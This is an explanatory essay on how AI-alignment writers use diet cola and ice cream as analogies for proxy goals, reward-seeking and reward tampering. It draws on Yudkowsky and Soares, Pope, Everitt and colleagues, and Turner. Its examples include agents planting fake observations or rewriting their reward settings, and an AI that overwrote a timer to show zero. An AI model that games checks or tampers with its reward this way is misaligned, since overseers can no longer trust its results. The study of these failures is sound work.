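# Artificial sweeteners in AI alignment arguments: satisfying evolution's proxy or seeking one's own reward signal

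## Sweeteners, fitness, reward and the two readings

A person who chooses diet cola over ordinary cola gets a sweet taste with almost no energy. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have used this choice and others like it as a simple model of how training goes wrong, in which some process shaped the drinker towards one result and she now pursues something else. They disagree about what she pursues. She may be satisfying a taste that natural selection left in her because sweet foods nourished her ancestors, or she may be using the cola to activate her own brain's reward system, which is what she is really after. These would be different failures, and someone building an AI system would guard against them in different ways.

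### How diet cola comes to taste sweet

Diet cola contains a non-caloric sweetener, often aspartame, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy in the amounts used in a drink. Aspartame has about as much energy per gram as sugar, but far less of it is needed. *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* (Cornut, Belloir and colleagues, 2026) lists aspartame as 160 to 220 times as sweet as sucrose (table sugar), and sucralose, another sweetener, as 600 times as sweet. A can that needs 35 grams of sucrose would therefore need about 0.2 grams of aspartame or 0.06 grams of sucralose.

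Sugar and sweeteners taste alike because they act on the same receptor, a pair of proteins called TAS1R2 and TAS1R3 on the taste cells of the tongue. Cornut and colleagues report that cultured cells with both proteins respond to all the compounds that people find sweet. Mice that lack either protein lose nearly all their sensitivity to sugars and sweeteners. They still respond somewhat to sugars containing glucose, so animals probably have a way of detecting glucose without this receptor.

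Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, imaged the receptor with and without a sweetener. Sucralose sits in a cleft between two lobes of TAS1R2, and the lobes close around it, narrowing the angle between them from 112 to 103 degrees. The closure pushes a loop of TAS1R2 against its partner protein, and the lower parts of the two proteins separate, which seems to switch the receptor on. Since sucralose is sucrose with chlorine atoms added, the team infers that natural sugars probably bind in a similar way. *Biophysical and functional characterization of the human TAS1R2 sweet taste receptor* likewise places sucrose, glucose, fructose and aspartame at one main site on TAS1R2.

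Sweeteners imitate sugar imperfectly even on the tongue. According to *Molecular Dynamics Insights into TAS1R2 Transmembrane Domain Activation*, natural sugars also bind to TAS1R3, and the sweetener cyclamate acts on a different part of the receptor. The two colas also differ once swallowed, because only one delivers sugar to the gut and the blood.

### Selection and learning

Two processes led the drinker to like cola. The first is selection among genomes. Over many generations, people whose genes gave them useful tastes left more descendants, and those genes spread. The second is learning from reward during her own life. She tried cola, found it pleasant, and wanted it again. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on AI systems that would learn as brains do, distinguishes this kind of learning from learning facts. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains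 a new desire, while hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gives them only a new belief.

Both processes resemble the training of an AI system, but different things fill the roles.

| Role | Selection over generations | Learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Differences in reproduction, which make some genomes commoner | Brain mechanisms that strengthen whatever behaviour came before a reward signal |
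| Objective | Fitness, meaning success in passing on genes | The reward signal |
| Trained system | The genome, and with it the inborn liking for sweetness | The drinker's acquired desires and habits, such as reaching for diet cola |

The columns connect, because selection shapes the reward signal from which the individual then learns. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this relation a mathematical form. Take a learning agent $A$, a set $R_A$ of reward functions it might have, a range of environments $e$ it might be born into, and a fitness function $F$ that scores its whole life history $h$. The optimal reward function is the one under which the agent, learning as it goes, ends up with the highest expected fitness:

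$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[F(h)\right]$$

The formula does not require $r_A^{*}$ to resemble $F$, and in their simulations it did not. One agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every moment it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst, although thirst did not directly affect fitness. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent stayed very well hydrated but scored poorly on fitness.

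In a later simulation, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues had an agent forage for food it could not see from a distance. When rewarded only for what raised fitness, the agent got stuck and collected about 1 unit of fitness in a lifetime, compared with about 60 when it acted at random. It collected about 409 with the best reward function, which gave a small reward for eating and a much larger one for doing things it had not done lately. The same paper cites an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that explains this pattern. They argue that a creature that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, but a creature without that understanding does better if it also wants intermediate things such as food and sex. A liking for sweetness could be one of these intermediate wants. The simulations make that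 credible but don't establish it, because the researchers chose the fitness function and the set of possible rewards.

Words like "trainer" and "objective" also need some care in biology. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that in AI research an engineer supplies the reward function, whereas in animals it ultimately comes from evolution. No one wrote the animal's reward function or intended anything by it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness, a definition that doesn't refer to intention. Selection slowly brings reward into line with fitness but never finishes, because the conditions that determine fitness keep changing.

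So a sweetener might illustrate either of two gaps, one between fitness and the reward signal and one between the reward signal and what the drinker comes to want. In the comments on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, a post on an AI alignment forum, two participants argued over whether the second gap counts as a failure. One held that people who do not care about maximising their reward signal are misaligned with their own reward system. The other replied that the brain contains no single quantity like the reward in a learning program, and that its signals evolved to produce useful behaviour, which they can do without anyone maximising them. This is a good objection, because if nothing ever pushed the drinker towards maximising her reward signal, her indifference to it is not a malfunction.

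### Three accounts of the choice

The proxy reading holds that the drinker satisfies an evolved taste without getting the fitness benefit for which it was selected. For this to be true, sweetness must have accompanied something that raised fitness (presumably energy) in the conditions where the taste evolved, diet cola must satisfy the taste, and the drink must not provide the benefit. Any of these claims could be false. The last is less obvious than it sounds, because someone with too much food may be healthier without the sugar, in which case the drink could satisfy the taste and also do her some good.

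On the reward-seeking reading, the cola drinker aims to activate her own reward signal and uses sweetness as a means to do so. She would give up cola without regret for a tasteless substance that set off the signal more strongly. She would also lose interest in a cola that tasted the same but no longer set it off. If she would do neither, the reading is false of her. Taken to its limit, reward-seeking leads to wireheading, which means producing the reward signal directly, without the events that normally cause it.

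Another, more ordinary possibility is the trade-off account, in which a diet cola drinker values both sweet taste and her health, weight or appearance, and chooses what serves both. The physician Peter Attia similarly describes the appeal of sugar substitutes as the hope of keeping what people enjoy about sugar without the health concerns. This account would be wrong about a drinker who didn't care about the calories, or who kept choosing diet cola for its sweetness after learning that ordinary cola tasted better and would do her no harm.

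Neither the proxy reading nor the reward-seeking reading explains why she chose diet cola over ordinary cola, which is also sweet and, as far as anyone would guess in advance, at least as rewarding. Something about the sugar must have counted against ordinary cola, and only the trade-off account includes such a factor. If the alternative had been water, which isn't sweet, either of the other two readings could have explained her choice.

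The proxy reading can still be true of the same drinker. Selection may explain why sweetness appeals to her, while her worries about weight explain which sweet drink she buys. The reward-seeking reading is harder to combine with the others, because it implies that she does not value the sweet taste for itself, and they imply that she does. She could be a reward-seeker who also watches her weight, but then her concern about weight explains why she chose diet over ordinary cola, and her choice is no special evidence of reward-seeking.

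### Wanting sweetness, wanting pleasure and wanting the signal

People easily confuse the reward-seeking reading with a claim that almost everyone accepts, that reward signals shaped what the drinker likes, and this can make the reading look more plausible than it is. The discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* includes the example of a child with a crude brain circuit that responds to sugar when she is hungry. She learns to like lollipops if they are the only thing that sets it off, but would have learned to like chocolate if she had met only that. The circuit explains how she got the desire, but it does not follow that she desires the circuit's activity.

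Singh and colleagues stress that all of an animal's reward signals are internal to it, including those that follow a meal of ripe fruit. So the fact that reward signals arise inside the head doesn't support the reading that the drinker seeks their own reward signal, either. They also adopt a distinction from psychology between rewards, which are the objects or events that an animal comes back for, and reward signals, which neurons in the brain produce. Pleasure is a third thing the drinker might want. It is an experience that may accompany the neural signal without being the same thing.

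Two imaginary offers can distinguish wanting sweetness, wanting pleasure and wanting the neural reward signal. A cola drinker is offered a pill that gives her all the pleasure of a cola without the taste, and an implant that fires the same reward neurons as a cola but produces no feeling. If she wants sweetness for itself, she has no use for either. If she wants pleasure, she should take the pill and ignore the implant. She has a reason to accept the implant only if she wants the neural signal itself, and few people would probably see the point of it. Writers who call sweetener users reward-seekers may mean that they seek pleasure, which is a much more familiar motive.

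People also sometimes avoid reward on purpose. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* mentions people who avoid cigarettes for fear of addiction. Someone who does this foresees that smoking would change what she wants, and her present desires give her a reason to prevent that change. If she wanted only her own reward signal, a strong new source of it would be a reason to smoke, even if the damage to her lungs were a reason not to.

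*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) draws a similar distinction between goals that correlate with reward because of what the reward function rewards and goals tied to its physical implementation, the mechanism that delivers the feedback. Wanting sweetness is like the first kind, and wanting one's reward neurons to fire is like the second. Informal writing often blurs the two. For example, *lotuses and loot boxes*, a forum post about distraction, describes wireheading as taking over wherever reinforcement systems are easier to trick than to satisfy. That description would count anyone who enjoys a diet cola as wireheading, whether they wanted sweetness or the reward signal itself.

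### Two senses of gaming

People often say that sweetener users game evolution or trick their own brains. A taxpayer can game the tax code by studying it and claiming a deduction that the legislature never meant to allow. Another may get the same deduction because her software fills in the box. Both benefit from the flaw, but only the first exploits it knowingly, which requires some idea of what the rule was for.

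Much of the theory of proxies needs only the weaker sense. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect measure of a goal, the resulting pressure tends to make the measure worse. When the pressure comes from selection, no one has to understand the measure or intend to abuse it.

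Knowing exploitation requires more, since a person can knowingly game only a target that she represents, or has in mind in some form. The drinker surely represents sweetness, and probably her weight. She may have heard of dopamine. But unless she has read some biology, she does not represent fitness, so she cannot be cheating it, however badly her purchases serve it. A humorous post on the discovery of sweeteners, *There is way too much serendipity*, describes people as ignoring evolution's instructions and spending billions on "fake fuel", but most of those people were never aware of the instructions. Even a biologist who knows exactly why sugar tastes good to her may drink diet cola just because she likes it, rather than to get round natural selection.

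The reward-seeking reading therefore requires more than the proxy reading. The drinker must represent her reward signal, at least dimly, and act for its sake, whereas the proxy reading requires only that she like sweet things.

### What the evidence has to settle

Three questions of fact decide between these accounts.

1. *Is sweetness a proxy for fitness?* Cornut and colleagues treat sweet taste as a source of information about energy from carbohydrates, which is the usual view. *There is way too much serendipity* cites older work in which the sweetness of a sugar turned out to be a poor guide to its energy content. If sweetness never tracked anything that mattered to fitness, the proxy reading fails.

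2. *Does a sweetener fully activate reward circuitry*, the brain systems that compute and broadcast reward signals? Wang and colleagues caution that sweeteners may not reproduce all the effects that sugars have after they reach the receptor. If the response is only partial, a drinker in search of reward would do better with ordinary cola, and diet cola becomes an odd choice of example for reward-seeking.

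3. *What does the user aim at?* Here even the method is in dispute. Observers can infer goals from behaviour or look for them in a system's internal states, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with both approaches and conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too pessimistic about cola. Researchers can change the taste, the calories or the reward one at a time and watch which change alters the choice, and they can ask people why they buy what they buy, though people are not always right about their own motives.

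## How writers on AI risk have used sweet foods as an example

The example predates the current debate about AI and was at first unrelated to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote about taste buds in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) to explain an idea from evolutionary psychology, for which he cites John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Animals act on dispositions that selection fitted to past conditions, even when conditions change, rather than pursuing fitness itself. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. It now leads them to ice cream, which Yudkowsky calls a superstimulus because it combines more sugar, fat and salt than any food their ancestors had.

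In 2007, Yudkowsky separated several things that people run together when they ask what a taste bud is for. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and had children. Physically, it is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, so eating a food makes the eater want similar foods. Its consequence today may be a craving for chocolate, then weight gain, then fewer children. What eating chocolate means is up to the person who eats it. Yudkowsky himself thought chocolate tasted good, wished it did less harm, and would have accepted a change to either the chocolate or his biochemistry. Chocolate with the taste and without the harm is roughly what sweetener makers try to sell. He therefore explained the taste by the proxy reading, while his own attitude to chocolate fitted the trade-off account.

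*Adaptation Executors*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Grognor, argues that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. People's tastes mostly don't change this way.

### From ice cream to sucralose

By 2023 Yudkowsky was using the example to argue about AI. He said in a podcast interview that people evolved to want strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle, but that ice cream turned out to suit their taste buds better than any of these. Quintin Pope (2023) disputes the interview in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*.

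Sucralose appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) quotes their warning that an AI that acts subservient while it is weak may end up "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience" once it has the power. Sucralose has the taste people like in sugar but doesn't provide the energy that explains why they like it. Similarly, the AI would make something that has whatever it had come to like about serving people but doesn't involve serving them.

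AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares training an AI to the evolution of the human taste for sugar. Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, rather than directly giving them a desire for calorie-dense food. Their descendants later gained enough control over their surroundings to make sugar substitutes. Developers likewise cannot directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they train it on outward signs such as expressions of approval. An AI with more power than it had in training might drug people to make them express happiness. Or it might have some stranger preference, best satisfied by something that differs from human flourishing as much as sucralose differs from sugar.

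Yudkowsky and Soares explain the underlying theory in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online resources. It discusses junk food but does not mention sucralose. They argue that to make people want nutrition itself, selection would have had to find genes for a concept of health, for knowing which foods are healthy, and for connecting that knowledge to appetite. Linking certain tastes to an existing reward system was much easier. They compare people to squirrels, which hoard nuts because they want to, without any plan to survive the winter and breed.

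This is the proxy reading, since the account doesn't require anyone to want the activity of the reward system. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the reward-seeking reading when they say they think chatbots are learning to do whatever makes users press the thumbs-up button. Even then, the chatbot would be seeking the user's approval, an event outside it, rather than the number that a training program computes from that approval.

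They also acknowledge, in a footnote, that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat even when it conflicts with their cravings. This matters a good deal for diet cola, though little for ice cream, because many people who drink diet cola choose it based on what they know about nutrition.

Hanson's paraphrase of the book lists ice cream and sucralose together, as things that no one could easily have predicted people would like. Sweetness used to go with energy, and energy used to help people reproduce. Ice cream still supplies energy, but the extra energy no longer helps. Sucralose tastes sweet but supplies no energy, which may be an improvement for someone who already eats too much. It therefore shows a proxy separated from its target more clearly than ice cream does, but it is a worse example of the harm that separation can do. Soares's examples on the podcast Clearer Thinking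 in October 2025 were Oreos and Doritos, which supply extra energy, as ice cream does.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the book's argument from sweet foods runs roughly as follows.

1. Among our ancestors, people who took in more energy tended to leave more descendants.
2. Selection therefore favoured a liking for sweetness, which went with energy and was easier to produce than a concern for nutrition.
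3. Technology later produced foods that have the taste without the benefit.
4. People who can get these foods choose them for the taste.
5. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured could not have predicted these choices.
6. AI training resembles selection, in that it strengthens whatever inner drives happen to produce good scores, and a powerful AI will have options that it lacked in training.
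7. A powerful AI will therefore probably pursue things that its designers neither intended nor foresaw.

The claim that people choose such foods for the taste is true of ice cream but only partly true of diet cola, because taste does not explain why anyone prefers it to ordinary cola.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about prediction. In a forum discussion of Hanson's review, Falk Lieder argues that ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception were all foreseeable. He reasons that any creature with limited brainpower needs detectors for useful intermediate results, such as having found food. These detectors will check only a few features, mainly ones that mattered in the past, so a new stimulus with the same features should set them off. If that is right, designers could predict many of the analogous failures in AI and either prevent them or keep the system away from the inputs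 that cause them. Erich Grunewald replies that this works for simple cases but not for peacocks' tails, or for poetry, chess and monasticism. He thinks Lieder's model may show that some failures will occur, but not which ones.

Sucralose is close to the best case for Lieder. A biologist who knew that the sweet receptor responds to a molecule's shape, not its energy content, could have guessed that some molecule would fit the receptor and provide little energy, but not which one. For an AI designer, that general prediction may be enough if she can test a system for a whole class of false triggers, but it will not be enough if she has to name the trigger in advance.

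Hanson objects that the same argument would apply to human descendants. They will change under selection and culture in ways that no one can predict, so by that reasoning they too should be expected to kill anyone weaker than themselves. He also doubts that past selection is no guide to later wants, or that people can influence an AI only at the start. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also criticises the book's argument.

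Yudkowsky revised the example after a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to his claim that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. Ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while a mixture of equal parts honey and animal fat, both available to our ancestors, is 41% sugar and 50% fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought the analogy still held and was perhaps more meaningful. People ended up preferring a food that only partly resembles the scarce foods of the past, and their liking for it depends on features such as coldness that have no obvious connection with ancestral diets. He mentioned sugar substitutes only in passing, adding in parentheses that the sugar might even have been replaced with allulose, a sweet-tasting sugar that supplies little energy.

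In the revised example, people want an odd combination that an observer would probably not have predicted, rather than simply more of what selection had taught them to want. The book makes the same point with an imaginary alien who knows that humans evolved to like fat, sugar and salt, and predicts that they will eat bear fat with honey and salt flakes. The commenter who had raised the objection guessed that cold and fizz may get people past a natural dislike of excessive sweetness, since warm ice cream and flat cola taste too sweet, while the sugar still rewards them when it reaches the blood. If so, diet cola should disappoint people, because it is cold and fizzy but delivers no sugar.

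### Pope's objection

Pope, an alignment researcher who estimated the chance of doom at around 5%, thinks the ice cream example shows nothing worrying about AI. He objects that Yudkowsky tells the story as an allegory and leaves out the mechanism, which Pope describes as a chain of causes.

Ancestors who happened to eat foods high in sugar, fat and salt had more children, so selection favoured reward circuitry that made them seek such foods. People today have inherited circuitry that fires when they eat sugar, fat or salt, though how strongly depends on their mood and how full they are. When someone eats ice cream, the circuitry fires and they become more inclined to eat it again, an inclination we call a food preference. Companies can make money from foods that create strong preferences, so they make ice cream.

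No learner in this chain carries a lesson over to a situation where it does not apply. The person who ate ice cream received reward and then wanted more, as anyone who knows what reward does would have expected. Pope's lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this may be difficult, because developers often use reward functions that a program has learned, and they do not know exactly what these functions reward. But he sees no need for the wholly new approach to AI that Yudkowsky calls for.

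In the comments below the post, he generalized the point. A learner may do something because its trainers rewarded it for doing exactly that, or for some other reason, such as an accidental correlation in the training data. The taste for ice cream arises in the first way. An AI that went wrong in the same way would therefore misbehave and be rewarded for it during training, where its developers could see. In the scenarios that most concern alignment researchers, the AI instead behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

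None of this commits Pope to the reward-seeking reading. The eater in his chain acquires a preference for ice cream, and elsewhere in the post he writes that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He and Yudkowsky therefore largely agree about what the eater wants, but they disagree about which part of the story corresponds to training an AI.

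### Two processes called training

Pope later added a long passage on this question, after some comments persuaded him it needed more explanation. He divides any learning system into three levels. The genome corresponds to an AI's training code, which fixes how learning works. The connections between neurons correspond to the weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned. The brain's momentary activity corresponds to the network's activity as it processes an input. Selection acts on the genome and hardly at all on the connections, since children do not inherit what their parents learned.

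A modern ice cream eater is a new learner with much the same genome as an ancestral hunter, but she grew up among different foods and received rewards for eating them. Pope describes the two as separate training runs. Their different tastes are no more surprising than differences between two AI systems trained on different data.

| | Selection is the training | Learning within a lifetime is the training |
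|---|---|---|
| Who takes this view | Yudkowsky and Soares | Pope |
| What the training included | Ancestral foods such as fruit, honey and meat | Whatever the person has eaten, including ice cream |
| What comes after training | Life among modern foods | Nothing separate, because learning continues |
| What a liking for ice cream shows | A taste has come apart from the fitness it once served | Reward worked as it normally does |

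One of several readers who replied to Pope said that he had mistaken the metaphor's subject, which is humans becoming misaligned with evolution, not people's conscious strategies for activating their reward circuits. Ice cream does activate those circuits, the reader argued, so eating it is not a mistake at that level. As an example of a real mistake at that level, the reader imagined someone who learns to enjoy licking cold things and then puts his tongue on a metal pole in winter.

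The reply is right about what Yudkowsky meant, as the 2007 essay and the book's online resources confirm. It is less fair to Pope, who described habits that reward strengthens and did not mention conscious strategies. The same reader took Pope to mean that some parts of a person evaluate reward and others plan how to activate the evaluating parts. That would be close to the reward-seeking reading, but Pope's chain does not depend on that reading. The reader thinks the core values that need aligning are in the evaluating parts, while the planning parts hold mainly instrumental goals.

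Another participant thought that evolution and learning within a lifetime could both count as training. On this view, a language model's initial training corresponds to evolution, and its response to the text in front of it corresponds to a lifetime. The participant agreed with Pope that an agent doing what it gets reward for is not a failure of inner alignment, the fit between the training objective and the goals the system learns. But it could still be a failure of outer alignment, the fit between that objective and what the designers want. Designers may well fail in this way, because a simple objective is easier to set up than a correct one.

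A more impatient critic asked whether Pope was just proposing to use the true reward function. Pope replied that he was making no proposal, only denying that the example illustrates a failure of reinforcement learning that matters for alignment. The critic had also argued that explaining the taste for ice cream in terms of reinforcement learning doesn't answer Yudkowsky. On the critic's reading, Yudkowsky's complaint was that reinforcement learners predictably end up with such tastes, and he never claimed that this would be surprising under reinforcement learning theory.

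One commenter argued that once an AI learns from its own experience in the world, its designers control only the mechanism that issues rewards, not each reward, which puts them in evolution's position. Another replied that instead of letting the AI learn in the world, designers could record what it encounters, add the surprises to a simulator, and retrain it in batches under supervision.

### Where the fault lies

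Pope has a strong case against using the example to argue that an AI should be expected to change its behaviour on release because humans were trained in one environment and behaved differently in another. The human evidence for this is weak because modern people learned a great deal in the modern environment, while an AI whose weights stay fixed after training does no new learning.

But the example also supports a more modest claim, that a reward tied to an easily detected feature will teach a learner to pursue that feature even when the benefit is missing. Pope's causal account illustrates this. It begins with ancestors who did better by eating certain foods, and it requires selection to have produced circuitry that responds to sugar, fat and salt rather than to nutrition. The book starts from the same premises. Pope moves the fault from the learner to the reward, but this doesn't change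 the outcome for someone who drinks diet cola. The question for AI is then whether developers can choose rewards better than selection did.

AI developers have some clear advantages over natural selection. As Pope points out, they can choose the training data, decide what to reward, and correct errors as they notice them, while selection only adjusts the reward circuitry slightly from one generation to the next. The discussion of Hanson's review includes a passage by Maarten Boudry on dogs, which breeders have made meek and friendly by not letting aggressive animals reproduce. Dogs show that deliberate selection can produce roughly the character the breeder wanted, but not what would happen if the dogs became more capable than the breeders, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

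The advice not to reward bad actions also has a limit, because developers can withhold reward only from actions they see. The book's sucralose version of subservience is something an AI would invent later. Pope could answer that an AI that has never been rewarded for such a thing has no reason to want it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the AI already has the underlying preference and needs only an opportunity to satisfy it.

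Sweeteners bear on this disagreement more directly than ice cream does. Someone who grew up on sugary drinks may buy her first diet cola because she expects it to be sweet. She has never drunk one, so reward for drinking diet cola cannot explain her choice. She has extended a desire she learned from sugar to something new, and Pope's chain does not cover that step because it starts with the first mouthful. If the diet cola rewards her as much as sugar would have, she was right to extend the desire, and her lifetime learning has not gone wrong. If it rewards her less, she has misgeneralized by Pope's own standard, though she may soon correct the mistake because she keeps learning from what she drinks. The outcome depends on how much of sugar's reward comes from its taste and how much from its effects after she swallows it.

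## Which step between food and reward a sweetener changes

Six steps lead from a mouthful of cola to a lasting taste for it.

1. *Food.* The drinker takes in a liquid that contains either sugar or a sweetener.
2. *Receptor.* Sweet molecules switch on the receptor on her tongue.
3. *Taste signal.* Nerves carry a signal from her taste cells to her brain.
4. *Reward computation.* Reward circuitry combines that signal with others, such as signs of hunger, to set the size of the reward.
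5. *Reward signal.* The circuitry broadcasts the result to other parts of the brain.
6. *Learning.* The signal strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, so she becomes more likely to buy cola again.

This is a simplification, since the brain probably has no single reward number. Sugar can reach the fourth step by a second route, through the gut and blood, and animal experiments suggest that part of its reward comes from that route.

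A sweetener replaces the food but doesn't change the receptor or the circuitry. Both respond to it much as they do to sugar, but little or no signal arrives by the second route. An electrode in the brain produces the reward signal directly, without food, the tongue or taste. Someone who wants a sweet taste needs those three steps, which someone who wants the reward signal could do without.

### Changing the inputs and changing the function

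Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a similar chain for artificial agents. They define a reward function as anything that turns information about the world into a number for an agent to maximise. In a simplified version of their notation, the reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = R\big(O(S_t;\,\Theta^{O}_t);\;\Theta^{R}_t\big)$$

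$S_t$ is the state of the world, including what is in the glass. The settings $\Theta^{O}_t$ determine what the agent observes in that state, and the settings $\Theta^{R}_t$ determine how much reward it gets for each observation. An agent tampers with the reward function's inputs if it changes how the state produces observations, and with the function itself if it changes how observations produce reward or overwrites the reward.

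They illustrate both with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area. In one version, the agent sees only four nearby squares and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view, so it earns the most reward by adding four fakes and then walking to the goal area. In another version, the agent can step on the tiles that store the reward settings. It sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to plus one and collects everything, but its view of the grid stays accurate.

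Everitt and colleagues give virtual reality as a human example of input tampering. They say people develop it partly to fool their reward functions about how interesting their surroundings are. Their example of tampering with the function itself is electrodes, such as those Olds and Milner's rats used to stimulate themselves in 1954, forgetting to eat and sleep. They add that one can also see hedonic drugs as raising reward directly, but they present this as a way of classifying drugs, not as a finding about how any particular drug works.

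They do not discuss sweeteners, and their definitions allow two answers. They count holding a picture in front of a camera as input tampering, even though the camera itself is unaltered, because the picture breaks the link between what the camera shows and the features that matter for the task. If energy is the feature that matters in food, diet cola would be input tampering too, because it leaves the tongue unaltered but breaks the link between sweetness and energy.

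But they distinguish tampering from gaming, in which a badly specified reward function gives some state more reward than it deserves and the agent seeks out that state. If what matters is sweetness, the drinker hasn't tampered with anything, because diet cola really is sweet. Whether a case counts as tampering or gaming depends on what the designer intended, and the sweet receptor had no designer. The nearest substitute for that intention is whatever feature explains why selection favoured the receptor. If that feature was energy, a sweetener in effect tampers with the inputs.

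| What the person uses | First step it changes | Where it fits in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Diet cola | Food | Input tampering if the receptor is there to detect energy, gaming if it is there to detect sweetness |
| An imaginary tablet that makes water taste sweet | Receptor | Input tampering |
| A hedonic drug | Reward computation or reward signal | Tampering with the function |
| An electrode in the reward circuitry | Reward signal | Tampering with the function |

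The tongue could be classed as either part of the reward function or one of its inputs. The same question came up in the comments on Turner (2025), *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, about an AI that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer to show zero. One commenter proposed asking where on the causal chain the intervention happens, and treated the timer as an input, like a camera, while admitting that there are probably edge cases. By the same reasoning, the tongue is an input, because numbing it would change what the reward circuitry receives but not what the circuitry does with it.

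That commenter also noticed that the cases people call reward hacking involve interventions early in the chain, although people discuss them as if the agent meant to affect the reward signal at the end. A writer makes a similar shift by going from saying that sweeteners trick the tongue to saying that drinkers want dopamine. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) points out another ambiguity in the term, which can mean either that training reinforced unwanted behaviour that scored well or that a model cheats on a task described in its instructions. A liking for diet cola could at most resemble the first, because no one gave the drinker instructions.

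### Two repairs and what they would do to the drinker

Everitt and colleagues examine several ways to stop an agent from tampering. One, which they credit to Hibbard, computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens still knows where the real ones are, so the fakes earn it nothing. A drinker with a reward system like this would stop enjoying diet cola once she read the label. People enjoy diet cola even when they know what it is, so much of their reward must depend on the taste, regardless of how much energy they believe it contains.

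The other repair, which they trace to Schmidhuber, makes an agent judge future events by its present reward function. At time $k$ it stops maximising the total on the left and maximises the total on the right:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta^{R}_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta^{R}_k)$$

An ordinary reward maximiser gains by changing its reward function to give more reward later, but the repaired agent does not, because it evaluates the future with its current reward function. A drinker built this way would refuse the electrode, which does nothing her present tastes favour, and keep drinking diet cola, which satisfies them. A person can therefore pursue the things her reward circuitry rewards without wanting to tamper with it.

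### Turner's test

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) proposes a test for a "reward optimizer". The agent must get a lot of reward and reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner's example is someone who would rather get the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward. Unlike the reward-seeking reading, the test does not require the agent to represent reward explicitly.

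Applying the test to cola requires deciding what the task is. If the task is to take in energy, someone who picks diet cola over a nourishing but tasteless porridge has chosen reward without the task, and so has anyone who ever ate for flavour. The test then detects only the gap between reward and nourishment, which the proxy reading already describes. If the task is to taste something sweet, the test can tell a reward-seeker from someone who likes sweetness, because the choice is between brain stimulation without a drink and a sweet drink that brings no reward.

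Turner thinks most people have at least a weak preference for good experiences. He expects that most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. But he doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signals, so this preference need not be a desire for those signals.

### How thoughts about reward could take over

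The test comes with an account of how reward shapes a learner, which uses the example of a woman who goes out for pizza with friends. Her first bite triggers reward in her brain, and a process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see her friends. None of these thoughts is about reward, so her interest in pizza and friends grows. If she had been thinking that eating pizza would activate her reward circuitry, the same process would have strengthened that thought. If this happened often enough, she could come to act for the sake of reward, which might eventually lead to wireheading.

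On this account, two people might buy the same cola for years but learn different things from drinking it, depending on what they want from it. Someone who wants something sweet comes to like sweet drinks more, while someone who wants a dopamine hit becomes a little more inclined to seek dopamine hits, whether from cola or something else.

Training on reward selects for agents that get a lot of it, but this does not show that they will want it. Turner points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for pursuing reward, the goal and red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for fitness but did not produce people who pursue it. The argument leaves open which of the correlated things a learner will come to want.

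Mathematical results guarantee that certain learning methods end up with the most rewarding behaviour possible. He replies that these guarantees assume conditions no real learner meets, such as trying everything. If the guarantees applied to people, a person's learning would force her to cross the world for cocaine she had never tried. The drinker likewise never samples most sources of reward, so her learning cannot reinforce seeking them.

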